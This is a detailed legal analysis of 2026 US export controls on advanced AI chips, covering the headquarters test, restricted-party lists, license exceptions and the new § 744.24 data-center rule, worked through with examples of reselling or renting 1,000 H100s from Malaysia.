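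On May 31, 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that ".a" chips still needed a license for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, even in countries where other buyers needed none. BIS had promised not to enforce the *new* requirements of the AI diffusion rule, but the headquarters test was older than that rule.

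The guidance settled BIS's position on future sales but left some doubt about sales made in the preceding year. A company that sold chips to a Chinese-owned buyer in July 2025, for example, could argue that it had relied on a public announcement. BIS does not accept that the requirement ever lapsed, and the guidance refers readers to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. In the November 2026 rule, BIS describes the headquarters requirement as already in force for exports, reexports and in-country transfers, which removes any remaining doubt about current law.

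The May guidance does not require "bona fide" operators of data centers that already had such chips to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of them, as long as their activities otherwise comply with the EAR. Without this assurance, a Chinese-owned operator in Malaysia might have had to switch off its servers, because the EAR prohibit a range of dealings with goods that a person knows were supplied in violation of the rules.

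The allowance lasts only until BIS gives further notice, and it does not authorize the purchase of additional chips. "Disposal" is the least clear of the four activities. An operator could reasonably read it to cover scrapping servers, but selling working servers to another user is a new transfer and may need its own license. The allowance also does not exempt operators from the separate November control on data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

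Minority shareholdings make the test harder to apply. If the Shanghai group owns 40% of a Malaysian company and a Malaysian family holds the rest, the company's ultimate parent is probably not Chinese. But a shareholder agreement might still give the Shanghai group control, so the seller needs to know who controls the company as well as who owns the shares.

A company that moves its headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore and has no Chinese parent may no longer meet the headquarters test. It would then need a license for H100s in Singapore because of the location. For H100s in Germany, it may meet neither test, though a seller would have strong reason to investigate a recent move from China.

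### The Entity List and other restricted parties

The next check is whether any party to the transaction is on BIS's Entity List, which names foreign parties whose activities BIS considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Each entry states which items need a license and how BIS will review an application. Many entries cover everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary office equipment, and apply a presumption of denial.

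The restrictions can apply if a listed party is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee such as a forwarding agent, the ultimate consignee or the end user, so a seller has to check all of them. For example, a sale to an unlisted company in Japan can need a license if a listed company handles the delivery.

When BIS issued its October 2023 chip controls, it also added two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The entries carry the footnote 4 designation, so foundries abroad need a license before supplying chips to these companies. Finished H100s are already subject to the EAR, so any listed buyer needs close attention from the chips' owner.

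Three other BIS lists have different effects:

- The Denied Persons List names people and companies that have lost their export privileges, often after a violation. A seller generally may not supply them with items subject to the EAR at all.
- The Unverified List names parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. A seller cannot use a license exception for them and must obtain a written statement from them even when no license is necessary.
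- The Military End-User List identifies some companies that need a license for certain items because of their military connections. It is not complete, so an unlisted company can still be a military end user.

BIS traditionally treated a subsidiary as legally separate from its parent, so putting a company on the Entity List did not automatically restrict its subsidiaries, though having a listed parent was a warning sign. A listed company could therefore set up an unlisted subsidiary and try to buy through it.

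The "affiliates rule" of September 30, 2025 was meant to end this practice. It extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which one or more listed parties hold a combined stake of at least 50%, directly or indirectly, as Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities* explains. If one listed company owns 30% of a data center operator in Frankfurt and another owns 25%, the rule would restrict the operator because their combined share is 55%.

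Indirect ownership can work differently from what simple multiplication suggests. If a listed company owns 60% of a holding company, and the holding company owns 50% of the Frankfurt operator, the listed company's economic share is only 30%:

0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

The operator would still come under the rule. The 60% stake in the holding company makes that company subject to a license requirement, and the rule also counts ownership by unlisted companies restricted in this way.

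BIS suspended the affiliates rule on November 10, 2025, during a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it through January 10, 2027, without giving a reason for the new date. BIS says it will consider the public comments on the rule in later rulemaking, which leaves open whether the rule will return unchanged.

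As of early December 2026, the 50% threshold therefore creates no license requirement. A seller planning to deliver chips in late January should still check the buyer's owners against the lists now, because the rule will take effect again unless BIS acts. The suspension does not affect the headquarters test. An unlisted Malaysian subsidiary of a listed Chinese company already needs a license for controlled AI chips because its ultimate parent is Chinese.

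The two tests would overlap, but the affiliates rule would also cover a German subsidiary of a listed company from the United Arab Emirates, which the headquarters test does not cover. It would not cover a German subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese retailer, which falls under the headquarters test.

### Restricted end uses

The planned use may require a license even if the destination and the parties do not. Part 744 of the EAR requires licenses for uses connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and with missiles. It also restricts certain military and military intelligence uses, with different rules for different countries. Another provision covers supercomputers in D:5 countries and Macau.

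These controls depend largely on what the seller knows. If a Japanese engineering company says it will use H100s to model wind turbines, the seller can normally accept that explanation because it is plausible. But if the buyer discusses a missile program in its emails, the sale may need a license even though Japan is a close US ally.

The November control in § 744.24, on data centers that serve companies from D:5 countries and Macau, also depends on the seller's knowledge. It applies worldwide, so a sale can need a license even if no rule based on location, ownership or lists requires one.

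### License exceptions that remain

A license exception lets the seller proceed without an individual license if the transaction meets its conditions. The EAR's ten general prohibitions define what is forbidden without authorization. According to BIS's *License Exceptions*, the exceptions in Part 740 apply to license requirements under General Prohibitions One (classification and destination), Two (foreign products with US content), Three (foreign direct products) and Eight (goods in transit). They usually do not cover denial orders, which come under General Prohibition Four, or restricted end uses and end users, which come under Five.

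An exception that covers an H100's destination does not normally permit a sale to a company on the Entity List or for a missile project. BIS treats the headquarters test more flexibly. In its May guidance, it allowed sellers to use the exceptions named in § 740.2(a)(9)(ii), which limits the exceptions available for advanced chips.

The following exceptions are the most relevant, though few help with a resale of H100s.

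| Exception | What it is for | Use in a resale of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) | Supplying private companies that develop, produce or store the hardware, if they are neither located nor headquartered in D:5 or Macau | Possible for a manufacturer or warehouse, but not for a buyer that will run the chips |
| Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) | Less powerful chips, and powerful ones not designed or marketed for data centers | None, because the H100 is a ".a" chip for data centers |
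| Servicing and Replacement of Parts and Equipment (RPL) | Repairs and one-for-one replacement of parts | Replacing a failed board, but not selling a working server or building up spares |
| Governments (GOV) | Certain deliveries to government bodies, chiefly US agencies and personnel | Only for an eligible government recipient |
| Technology and Software Unrestricted (TSU) | Certain operating information and software updates | None for the hardware |

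The AI diffusion rule created ACM, which is still in effect even though the rule is not. It lets suppliers send chips through factories in countries such as Malaysia without a license for each step. A server manufacturer in Penang that assembles H100s into finished machines may qualify. But a Malaysian data center that buys the servers won't be using them for manufacturing or storage, so the manufacturer must determine again whether it needs a license for that sale.

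The AI diffusion rule also introduced the exceptions AIA, for certain recipients linked to allied countries, and LPP, for limited quantities. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed a number of that rule's exceptions in November but kept ACM. Advice that relies on AIA or LPP is therefore out of date, and a seller should check the conditions of any other exception in the current Part 740 before using it.

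### How BIS reviews an application

If no exception applies, the seller must obtain a license before delivery. A foreign owner can apply for a reexport license itself rather than rely on the original American exporter. The chance of approval depends on the review policy, and the EAR commonly use three. Under a presumption of approval, BIS expects to grant the license unless it finds a particular problem. Under case-by-case review, it starts with no declared preference. Under a presumption of denial, it expects to refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

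Under the June 2026 text, license applications for D:5 countries and Macau face a presumption of denial, with one exception dating from January. The presumption covers deliveries to those places and deliveries elsewhere to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent there. If an application fits more than one policy, the policy for D:5 and Macau prevails, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan cannot benefit from more favorable treatment for Japan. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in November does not include a change to this policy.

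The January 2026 exception allows case-by-case review for products below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with faster and larger memory, has about the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it is below both limits. The standard server version of the H100, with a bandwidth of about 3,350, is also below both. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000, and exceeds both.

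Whether an application qualifies for case-by-case review depends on where the chip ships from as well as on its performance. The case-by-case policy refers only to "exports", while the presumption of denial for all remaining applications covers "exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country)". *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, also describes the case-by-case policy as one for exports from the United States. An H200 shipped from California to Shanghai can receive case-by-case review, while an identical one shipped from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai faces a presumption of denial.

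The conditions help explain the difference. Applicants must certify that there is sufficient supply in the United States, have a third party test the products there, and provide safeguards concerning customers and remote access. A foreign owner could try to bring its chips to the United States, have them tested and apply to export them from there. The word "exports" does not rule this out, but the conditions suit a manufacturer with new stock better than a data center selling used servers.

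The easier policy also applies only to end users *located in* China or Macau. An American exporter can receive case-by-case review for H200s going to the Shanghai group in Shanghai, but faces a presumption of denial if the chips go to the group's subsidiary in Malaysia. If BIS mainly feared Chinese companies' access to computing power, it would be hard to justify treating the Malaysian site more harshly. The policy makes more sense as a controlled sales channel to China, with every shipment passing through the United States, than as a general judgment that H200s are safe for Chinese companies.

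The outlook for the five added countries is less clear. BIS promises case-by-case review for the new data center control in its summary of the November rule, but states no policy there for the country requirement. The June text's general policy for many regional stability controls, including those in paragraph (a)(6), is to consider case by case whether a shipment could help a country's military in a way that would upset the regional balance. That policy may serve as a fallback, but an applicant should first check whether the current § 742.6(b)(10) contains a more specific one. The generous country quotas that appeared in that paragraph in June were part of the AI diffusion rule and are no basis for planning a sale.

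### Five resales of 1,000 H100s

The Malaysian operator's choice of buyer now matters a great deal. Suppose it sells its 1,000 H100s in December 2026, in servers classified under 4A090.a, and each buyer will use them for ordinary commercial work. Unless stated otherwise, nobody in the deal is on a restricted party list, and no buyer will serve Chinese customers on a large scale.

| Buyer | Legal event | License needed? | Review policy |
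|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company with a Malaysian parent | In-country transfer | Yes | To be checked in § 742.6(b)(10) |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a US cloud company | In-country transfer | No, if the seller files the required reports | None |
| Malaysian subsidiary of the Shanghai group | In-country transfer | Yes, for two reasons | Presumption of denial |
| Japanese company in Japan | Reexport | No | None |
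| Chinese company in China | Reexport | Yes | Presumption of denial |

The sale to the Malaysian company shows the effect of the November rule most clearly. A month earlier, the operator could have made this sale without a license. Now it needs one because Malaysia is on the list, even though the buyer has no Chinese connection. ACM is unavailable because the buyer will run the chips. Selling the servers in small batches would not avoid the requirement, which has no minimum quantity.

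The operator could avoid the license by selling to the American cloud company's subsidiary. The operator would have to establish that the buyer has a US ultimate parent, since an American brand name or a minority American investor is not enough. It would also have to file the reports the exclusion requires. If the subsidiary later sold the servers to a local company, the exclusion would not cover that transfer, and the subsidiary would need a license.

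The Shanghai group's subsidiary triggers both the five-country requirement and the headquarters test. The headquarters test has applied since November 2023, so this sale would have needed a license even before Malaysia joined the list. The January 2026 policy does not apply, because the sale is a transfer within Malaysia and the end user is not in China. BIS would therefore start from a presumption of denial. If the subsidiary already had H100s, the May guidance might let it keep using them, but would not permit this purchase.

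The reexport to the Japanese company needs no license under § 742.6(a)(6)(iii), because Japan is in A:5 and outside the restricted D groups and the five added countries. Three changes in the facts could reverse that result. If the buyer were a subsidiary of the Shanghai group, the headquarters test would apply. If the operator knew that the buyer would send the servers on to China, it would have to treat China as the destination. If the servers came under 4A003.z or 5A002.z, the operator could need a license or a suitable exception under the older controls. The operator would also have to comply with Malaysian law, which has required a permit for exports of US-origin AI chips since July 2025.

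A direct sale to the company in China needs a license under both the destination and headquarters tests. The H100's performance is within the limits of the January policy, but the operator would be shipping from Malaysia, so the presumption of denial remains. If the buyer were instead a German carmaker that wanted the servers for its own data center in Shanghai, the headquarters test would not apply, but the reexport would still face a presumption of denial because the destination is China.

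## Data centers that serve companies based in China and other embargoed countries

The Malaysian operator could also keep its 1,000 H100s and rent them to a customer in Shanghai, which would send its data over a network and receive the results. Before November 2026, the operator generally needed no US license for this, although it would have needed one to sell the customer the same chips. Under § 744.24, which the November 2026 rule added to the EAR, the operator may now need a license because of the customers its chips serve, even if the chips never move.

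### The earlier position on cloud computing

BIS advisory opinions from 2009 and 2014 had treated the supply of cloud computing capacity as outside the EAR. The EAR control goods, software and technology, but a customer who rents computing time receives only the output of someone else's machine. BIS took a similar view of hosted software, according to Wiley Rein's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company could let foreigners run commercial software on its US server without this counting as an export, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

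Both opinions came years before BIS controlled AI chips, and they left a gap in the chip rules. From November 2023, the Shanghai group's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to buy a single H100 but could rent thousands from a Malaysian company without a license. BIS narrowed the gap slightly in May 2025, when a policy statement warned suppliers that they might need a license if they knew a data center would train AI models for companies from D:5 countries and that the models would be used in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover training an ordinary commercial model for a Chinese company.

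The new section requires a license to export, reexport or transfer chips for a data center that supplies enough computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. It still does not require a license to sell computing time as such. But an in-country transfer includes a change in end use, so an operator can make a transfer by connecting a new customer to servers it already runs. BIS can therefore regulate the arrangement without declaring that cloud computing is an export. Wiley Rein's lawyers conclude that the rule materially narrows the earlier position but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it.

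Shipping a chip from California to a data center in Virginia is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, because an export has to leave the United States and an in-country transfer has to take place within a foreign country. Section 744.24 therefore appears not to cover a data center in Virginia that rents H100s to the Shanghai group, although it covers one in Malaysia or Germany.

### Which chips, customers and transactions the section covers

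The section applies to controlled AI chips at both performance levels, so an operator cannot avoid it by choosing the weaker ".b" chips. Morrison Foerster lists the covered items as everything under 3A090 except high-bandwidth memory, everything under 4A090, the related ".z" items, and associated software and technology. Each ".b" chip has a TPP below 4,800, so an operator would need more than 2,500 of them to exceed the threshold.

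A customer counts if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. The Shanghai group's German subsidiary therefore counts, wherever its engineers work. A German carmaker does not count just because its staff log in from a branch office in Shanghai. But if the carmaker owns a separate company headquartered in China, that company probably counts, even though its parent is German.

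The section covers both direct and indirect access, and computing power supplied either "to" or "for" such a company. In *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*, the hardware news site TechPowerUp gives the example of a cloud reseller that trains models for a Chinese firm. If the Malaysian operator rents its servers to a reseller in Dubai that uses them to train a model for the Shanghai group, the group receives the computing power even if it never logs in.

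The section requires a license only if the person making the shipment or transfer knows of the planned use at that time. Suppose a distributor in Taiwan sells H100s to a data center in Germany. If the data center has already shown the distributor a contract to supply the Shanghai group on a large scale, the distributor needs a license before shipping. If the distributor has no reason to expect such a customer, the section does not require a license. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of that use, so a distributor cannot protect itself by not asking an obvious question.

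No company in the supply chain can rely on the de minimis allowance if it knows the chips are for a prohibited use. Suppose a Japanese company builds a $40 million prefabricated data hall that contains $3 million of US-made accelerators. The accelerators make up 7.5% of the hall's value, which would normally keep them under the 25% limit. But if the company knows that the hall will supply the Shanghai group above the threshold, the accelerators remain subject to the license requirement. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision because the control still applies to the US-origin chips inside the larger foreign product.

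The license requirement applies even if a data center has a US parent company or is in a favorable location. For example, an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary can receive H100s under the exclusion for US-owned companies but still need a license under § 744.24 if it will rent enough of them to Chinese companies.

### Converting the threshold into hardware

The section applies above 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of the individual chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold corresponds to:

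12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96 H100s

A data center that supplies 757 H100s provides 11,984,824 TPP, just below the threshold. One more chip brings the total to 12,000,656. TechPowerUp rounds the figure to 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in racks of 72. Each chip in the GB200 rack performs about 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 40,000 per chip and 2.88 million per rack. The later GB300 rack reaches its highest TPP at 4 bits, where each chip performs about 15,000 trillion dense operations per second, which gives a TPP of 60,000 per chip and 4.32 million per rack.

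| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units equal to 12 million TPP | Smallest whole number above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757.96 | 758 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 333.3 | 334 |
| GB200 rack of 72 chips | about 2.88 million | 4.2 | 5 |
| GB300 rack of 72 chips | about 4.32 million | 2.8 | 3 |

The threshold is thus roughly four racks of the first Blackwell generation, which is small for a commercial data center but useful for AI development. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which have about the same computing power as H100s. On 757 such chips, that training would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power without a license to repeat a leading training run from 2024, although BIS describes the rule as preventing the use of computing power on a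 scale that can train or run advanced models.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much capacity a customer can use at once rather than how much computing it does over time. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, but one that rents 800 for a week exceeds it, even though the first gets about 45 times as much computing.

The Malaysian operator's 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15,832,000, about a third above the threshold, so it would need a license to rent all of them to the Shanghai group. If the threshold counts only the computing power available to Chinese companies, the operator could rent the group 757 chips without a license and keep the other 243 for customers from elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's account supports that reading, because the firm applies the threshold to "access" and advises operators to consider separating the computing power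 they supply to the two kinds of customers. TechPowerUp describes aggregate TPP as the total for every accelerator in the facility, so a cautious operator might count all 1,000 chips even if Chinese customers used only a few.

A customer may have access to more chips than it usually uses. Many data centers pool their chips and assign each job to whichever ones are free, so a Chinese customer might use 100 H100s on an average day but be able to call on all 1,000 in the pool when it needs them. Since BIS refers to providing "access" to computing power, the operator would be safer with a technical limit that the customer cannot exceed than with a record of low average use.

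BIS's explanation of the rule also does not settle whether to add together the TPP of several Chinese customers that share a data center, because it uses both the singular "an entity" and the plural "companies." Three unrelated companies renting 300 H100s each, for example, would have about 4.7 million TPP individually and 14.2 million together. If the threshold applied to each customer separately, a large data center could serve Chinese companies exclusively, which would be hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose. An operator should therefore add the customers' TPP together unless BIS confirms that it need not.

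### Linked data centers

The section counts the computing power of "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold simply by dividing its chips between two buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites that pool their resources over a network, spread work among themselves and copy data to one another so that they function as one facility. A digital connection can be enough to link them.

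Suppose the operator supplies the Shanghai group with 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP. If software distributes the group's work between the sites and keeps their data synchronized, they are linked regardless of the distance between them, and together they provide 12.7 million TPP, which is above the threshold. If the sites run separately and share only an accounting system, they probably don't operate as a unified whole, and each remains below the threshold.

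The control is less clear when the customer creates the link. The Shanghai group could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators. Each operator would supply 11 million TPP, but the total would be 55 million, more than four times the threshold. The group could then use its own software to divide work among the five sites. Training one large model this way would be less efficient than in a single building, but answering users' requests with a finished model is easy to divide. On a strict reading the sites might become linked, but the control would be difficult to apply because it requires knowledge, and none of the operators would necessarily know about the other four.

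Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the aggregation method key issues for companies to raise with BIS before the comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

### When the customers change after delivery

Many data center operators don't know who their customers will be when they buy chips. If, after delivery, an operator begins to supply significant computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, BIS requires a license from "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". The original seller is not responsible for a use it had no reason to expect.

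The duty also applies to someone who bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export. If the Malaysian operator sells its H100s to a company in Japan, that company has to follow § 744.24 for as long as it uses them. It might need no license at first because it serves only Japanese universities. If it later agreed to provide the Shanghai group with access to 800 H100s, it would need a license before the service began, even though the servers had not moved since delivery.

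The license requirement can also arise gradually. Suppose the Japanese company supplies the group with 500 H100s in January, then increases the total to 700 in March and 800 in June. The service crosses the threshold in June, when the company adds the 758th chip. The company therefore has to recount the chips each time it expands a contract. It also has to watch for changes in ownership. If a Chinese group acquires a Japanese customer that already rents 800 H100s, the customer gains a Chinese ultimate parent while the service stays the same. BIS's description of the rule covers a data center that "starts providing" computing power to such companies. That fits this case reasonably well, though an operator could argue that it changed nothing itself.

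Different companies often own and operate the servers. A bank may own them, a specialist company may run them, and a reseller may deal with the customer. Because BIS names several possible applicants, the parties would do well to specify in their contract who will check the customers and who will apply. Otherwise, each may assume that another has done so.

In Malaysia and the other four added countries, an in-country transfer can need a license even below the threshold. Renting 100 H100s to a Chinese company is unlikely to change their end use enough to count as a transfer, because if it did, the 12 million threshold would have little effect in those five countries. But an operator that received its chips under a license naming the permitted customers has to follow that license's conditions, however small the new contract is.

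### Commercial recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show each person. BIS says these functions do not pose the same national security threat. Without the exclusion, Chinese companies that run large shopping and video services abroad could have needed a license for many of their ordinary operations.

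The exclusion depends on how the customer uses the computing power, not on what kind of company it is. According to TechPowerUp, a system that generates text, images, video or code does not qualify. For example, a Chinese-owned shopping app can use 2,000 H100s in Malaysia under the exclusion to rank products, but not to run a chatbot that writes product descriptions.

Mixed uses are harder to classify. If the app rents 800 H100s and uses 600 for ranking and 200 for a chatbot, its total of 12.7 million TPP is above the threshold, but the chatbot's share is only 3.2 million. Counting only the chatbot's chips would make sense, but the operator would need evidence that the division was real, because the same hardware can do both jobs and the customer could quickly switch all 800 to training a language model. The reporting duties attached to the exclusion give BIS some information about how companies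 use it. The boundary between the two uses is also likely to shift as recommender systems adopt methods from language models and start to generate text as part of a recommendation.

### Applications, existing services and shipments under way

BIS reviews applications under § 744.24 case by case. This is more favorable than the presumption of denial that the Shanghai group would face if it tried to buy the chips for its Malaysian subsidiary. The practical basis for this difference is that an operator can disconnect a customer, limit its use or keep records of its activity, whereas a seller loses most of its control at delivery. Case-by-case review does not guarantee approval, however, and a chip sale may need a license for other reasons that carry stricter review policies.

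Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau before November 19, 2026, have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Applying within that period is not enough. The EAR generally allow the government up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, so an operator that applied on December 5 might have no answer until early March. The comment period ends only about four weeks before the deadline, which leaves BIS little time to change the threshold for existing services in response to comments.

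BIS says that an operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This penalty is unusual. Normally, someone who makes a transfer without a required license violates the EAR and can face prosecution or a fine. But if a service began in 2025 and continues unchanged, it is difficult to identify a transfer that takes place in February 2027. BIS may have chosen to threaten future chip supplies because that penalty doesn't depend on a transfer having occurred. The threat would be effective against any operator that needs to replace or expand its hardware.

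The treatment of existing recommender services is less certain, and Morrison Foerster identifies the relationship between the 90-day provision and the exclusion as an issue. BIS's summary states the exclusion directly after the 90-day requirement and introduces it with "however", which suggests that an operator already supplying a recommender system does not need to apply. The operator should still make sure that the customer uses the chips for nothing else.

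The rule's 30-day savings clause lets qualifying shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect finish their journey under the old rules. The 30 days, counted from November 19, end on December 19, 2026. Clauses of this kind usually require an actual order and goods already aboard a carrier or on their way to one, so a contract for delivery in January would not qualify. The clause also does not give an operator another month to sign up new Chinese customers.

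### The dispute over earlier deployments

Morrison Foerster reports that, besides addressing future services, BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data center deployments that gave remote access to companies from D:5 countries and Macau. The issue is whether some of the suppliers and operators already needed a license.

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing rules, writing that the headquarters test already required a license to send advanced chips abroad "for" companies from D:5 countries and Macau. Its May 2026 guidance had instead referred to exports "to" such companies. The difference in wording could decide whether an export needed a license. If a Malaysian company bought 5,000 H100s to fill an order from the Shanghai group and gave the group exclusive use of them, the chips went to the Malaysian company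 but were arguably for the group. A broad reading of the headquarters test would have required a license even though the group never owned or held the chips.

The advisory opinions are the obvious reply to this argument. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* states that, before the November rule, US export controls did not stop data centers from providing remote access to users in places where the chips themselves would have needed a license. Companies had relied on that position for 17 years. BIS's description of the restrictions as "new" also supports the companies, and the agency would have had little reason to give existing services 90 days to obtain a license if they had already needed one.

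The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS express power over remote access, which suggests that many members also thought it lacked that power. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule as closing a loophole, which normally means a lawful way around a rule. The bill and the press release can't determine what the regulations meant in 2024, but they make it harder to argue that every company should have known it needed a license.

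The objection is strongest for an ordinary cloud provider that bought chips for general use and later rented some of them to a Chinese company. That is close to the service BIS had placed outside the EAR. The objection is weaker for a supplier that knew a data center existed only to serve one Chinese customer. BIS could argue that its opinions on supplying computing capacity never excused a seller from identifying the real end user of the hardware. Before imposing a penalty, a US court would probably also ask whether the companies had fair notice of BIS's interpretation.

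The dispute affects current decisions as well as possible penalties for past ones. If BIS is right that an earlier delivery violated the EAR, anyone who services or resells the chips knowing of the violation may also break the law. An operator that applies for a license before February 17 will have to describe its existing service, which may give BIS evidence about how that service began. A license to continue would not necessarily excuse the original delivery, so the operator needs legal advice on both risks before it files.

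### Reactions from governments and industry

The rule came from the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research organization, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS will still have to decide companies' applications and answer their questions about terms such as "linked data centers".

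The day before the rule took effect, CNA reported that Malaysia had told its data centers to comply (*Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, and analysts warned that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth. Malaysian operators face both of the rule's main license requirements, one based on their location and the other on their customers.

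In 2025, during an earlier controversy over chip diversion, Singapore's government said that it was not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it expected companies in Singapore to take account of those that applied to their business. Under that approach, a Singapore data center would have to deal with the commercial and legal risks of § 744.24 itself, even if local law did not require it to obtain a US license.

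Nvidia warned customers that the rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). The company had started to restrict such business before the rule appeared. A week earlier, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia's partners faced a quota of 51% non-Chinese use.

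A partner that meets Nvidia's quota can still exceed the legal threshold. If the quota refers to computing capacity, this becomes possible once a data center has about 1,550 H100s. On that reading, a data center with 1,000 H100s could rent up to 490 to Chinese companies, or about 7.8 million TPP, without a license under § 744.24. One with 2,000 could rent them 980, or about 15.5 million TPP, but would need a license unless the chips ran recommender systems.

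## What sellers and later owners must know, check and pass on

To keep its supply to Chinese companies below 12 million TPP, a data center operator must know who its customers are and who owns them. Many duties in the EAR depend on such facts and apply even to people who had nothing to do with the first export. *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the part of the EAR that defines violations, covers any "person", and in one section BIS adds that this includes "a non-U.S. Third Party".

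An owner that resells a chip or ships it abroad must have any license required for that transaction. An owner can also violate the EAR just by using a chip it knows was exported illegally. A buyer that has signed a statement about how it will use the chips must tell BIS if its plans change.

Some of these duties apply regardless of what a person knows. If the Malaysian operator delivers H100s to a Chinese-owned company without a license, it violates the EAR even if it honestly believed that the buyer's parent was Malaysian. Other rules do depend on knowledge, including many end-use controls and the ban on handling goods involved in a violation. Criminal charges require a willful violation.

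### What counts as knowledge

Under § 772.1 of the EAR, a person knows a fact if they are certain or practically certain of it, or if they have "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards facts they have or willfully avoids learning more. Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog, traces the "high probability" wording to 1996 and notes that the US law against foreign bribery uses the same concept for payments through agents.

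Suppose a dealer in Kuala Lumpur offers to buy all 1,000 of the operator's H100s. The dealer mentions in its emails that an engineer in Shanghai has to approve the configuration, and it asks the operator to leave the installation address blank. The operator's sales manager stops asking questions for fear of losing the deal. The emails and the manager's decision to stop asking could establish that the operator knew the chips were going to China, even though nobody said so. BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, even if the directors never saw the emails.

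In 2004 BIS proposed replacing "high probability" in the definition of "knowledge" and adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have made it easier to penalize a seller that was merely careless. The definition still has the old wording, so BIS has to show awareness or willful avoidance. The difference may be small in practice, because the definition also counts "reason to know" as knowledge. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, describes a July 2025 settlement over exports to China that depended on what the exporter had reason to know, and sees it as BIS escalating its use of the full definition.

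### The "Know Your Customer" guidance

BIS explains how companies should act under the knowledge standard in a supplement to Part 732 of the EAR. The guidance centers on "red flags", abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper use, user or destination. A seller that sees none can generally rely on what the customer says, unless another provision requires the seller to check.

Once a red flag appears, the seller must investigate and then reconsider all the information. If it finds an innocent explanation, it can go ahead. If it still has concerns, it should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a license application, and wait. In its January 2025 foundry rule, BIS also mentioned asking for an advisory opinion.

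BIS warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by having salespeople ask customers not to discuss the real destination. Such a policy does not protect a company from liability, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor.

Many of the red flags could apply to any product. A buyer might offer cash for expensive goods that companies normally finance, refuse routine installation, or name a freight forwarder as the final destination. Several later entries are more useful to someone selling or servicing AI chips:

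- Red flag 21 is an order that leaves the ultimate owner or user uncertain, such as one from a distributor that would never use the equipment itself.
- Red flag 22 is uncertainty about an item's license history, for example when the present owner probably could not have obtained the license it needed. It also applies to requests for repairs and upgrades.
- Red flag 23 is a request to service an item that a third party has altered for a more advanced use that would normally need a license.
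- Red flag 24 is a new customer whose senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on the Entity List.

These entries come from the January 2026 text, and BIS amended Part 732 in November, so sellers should check the current list. If a seller knows that a listed company owns part of a party to the deal, red flag 29 would require the seller to find out how large the stake is. BIS has suspended this red flag along with the affiliates rule.

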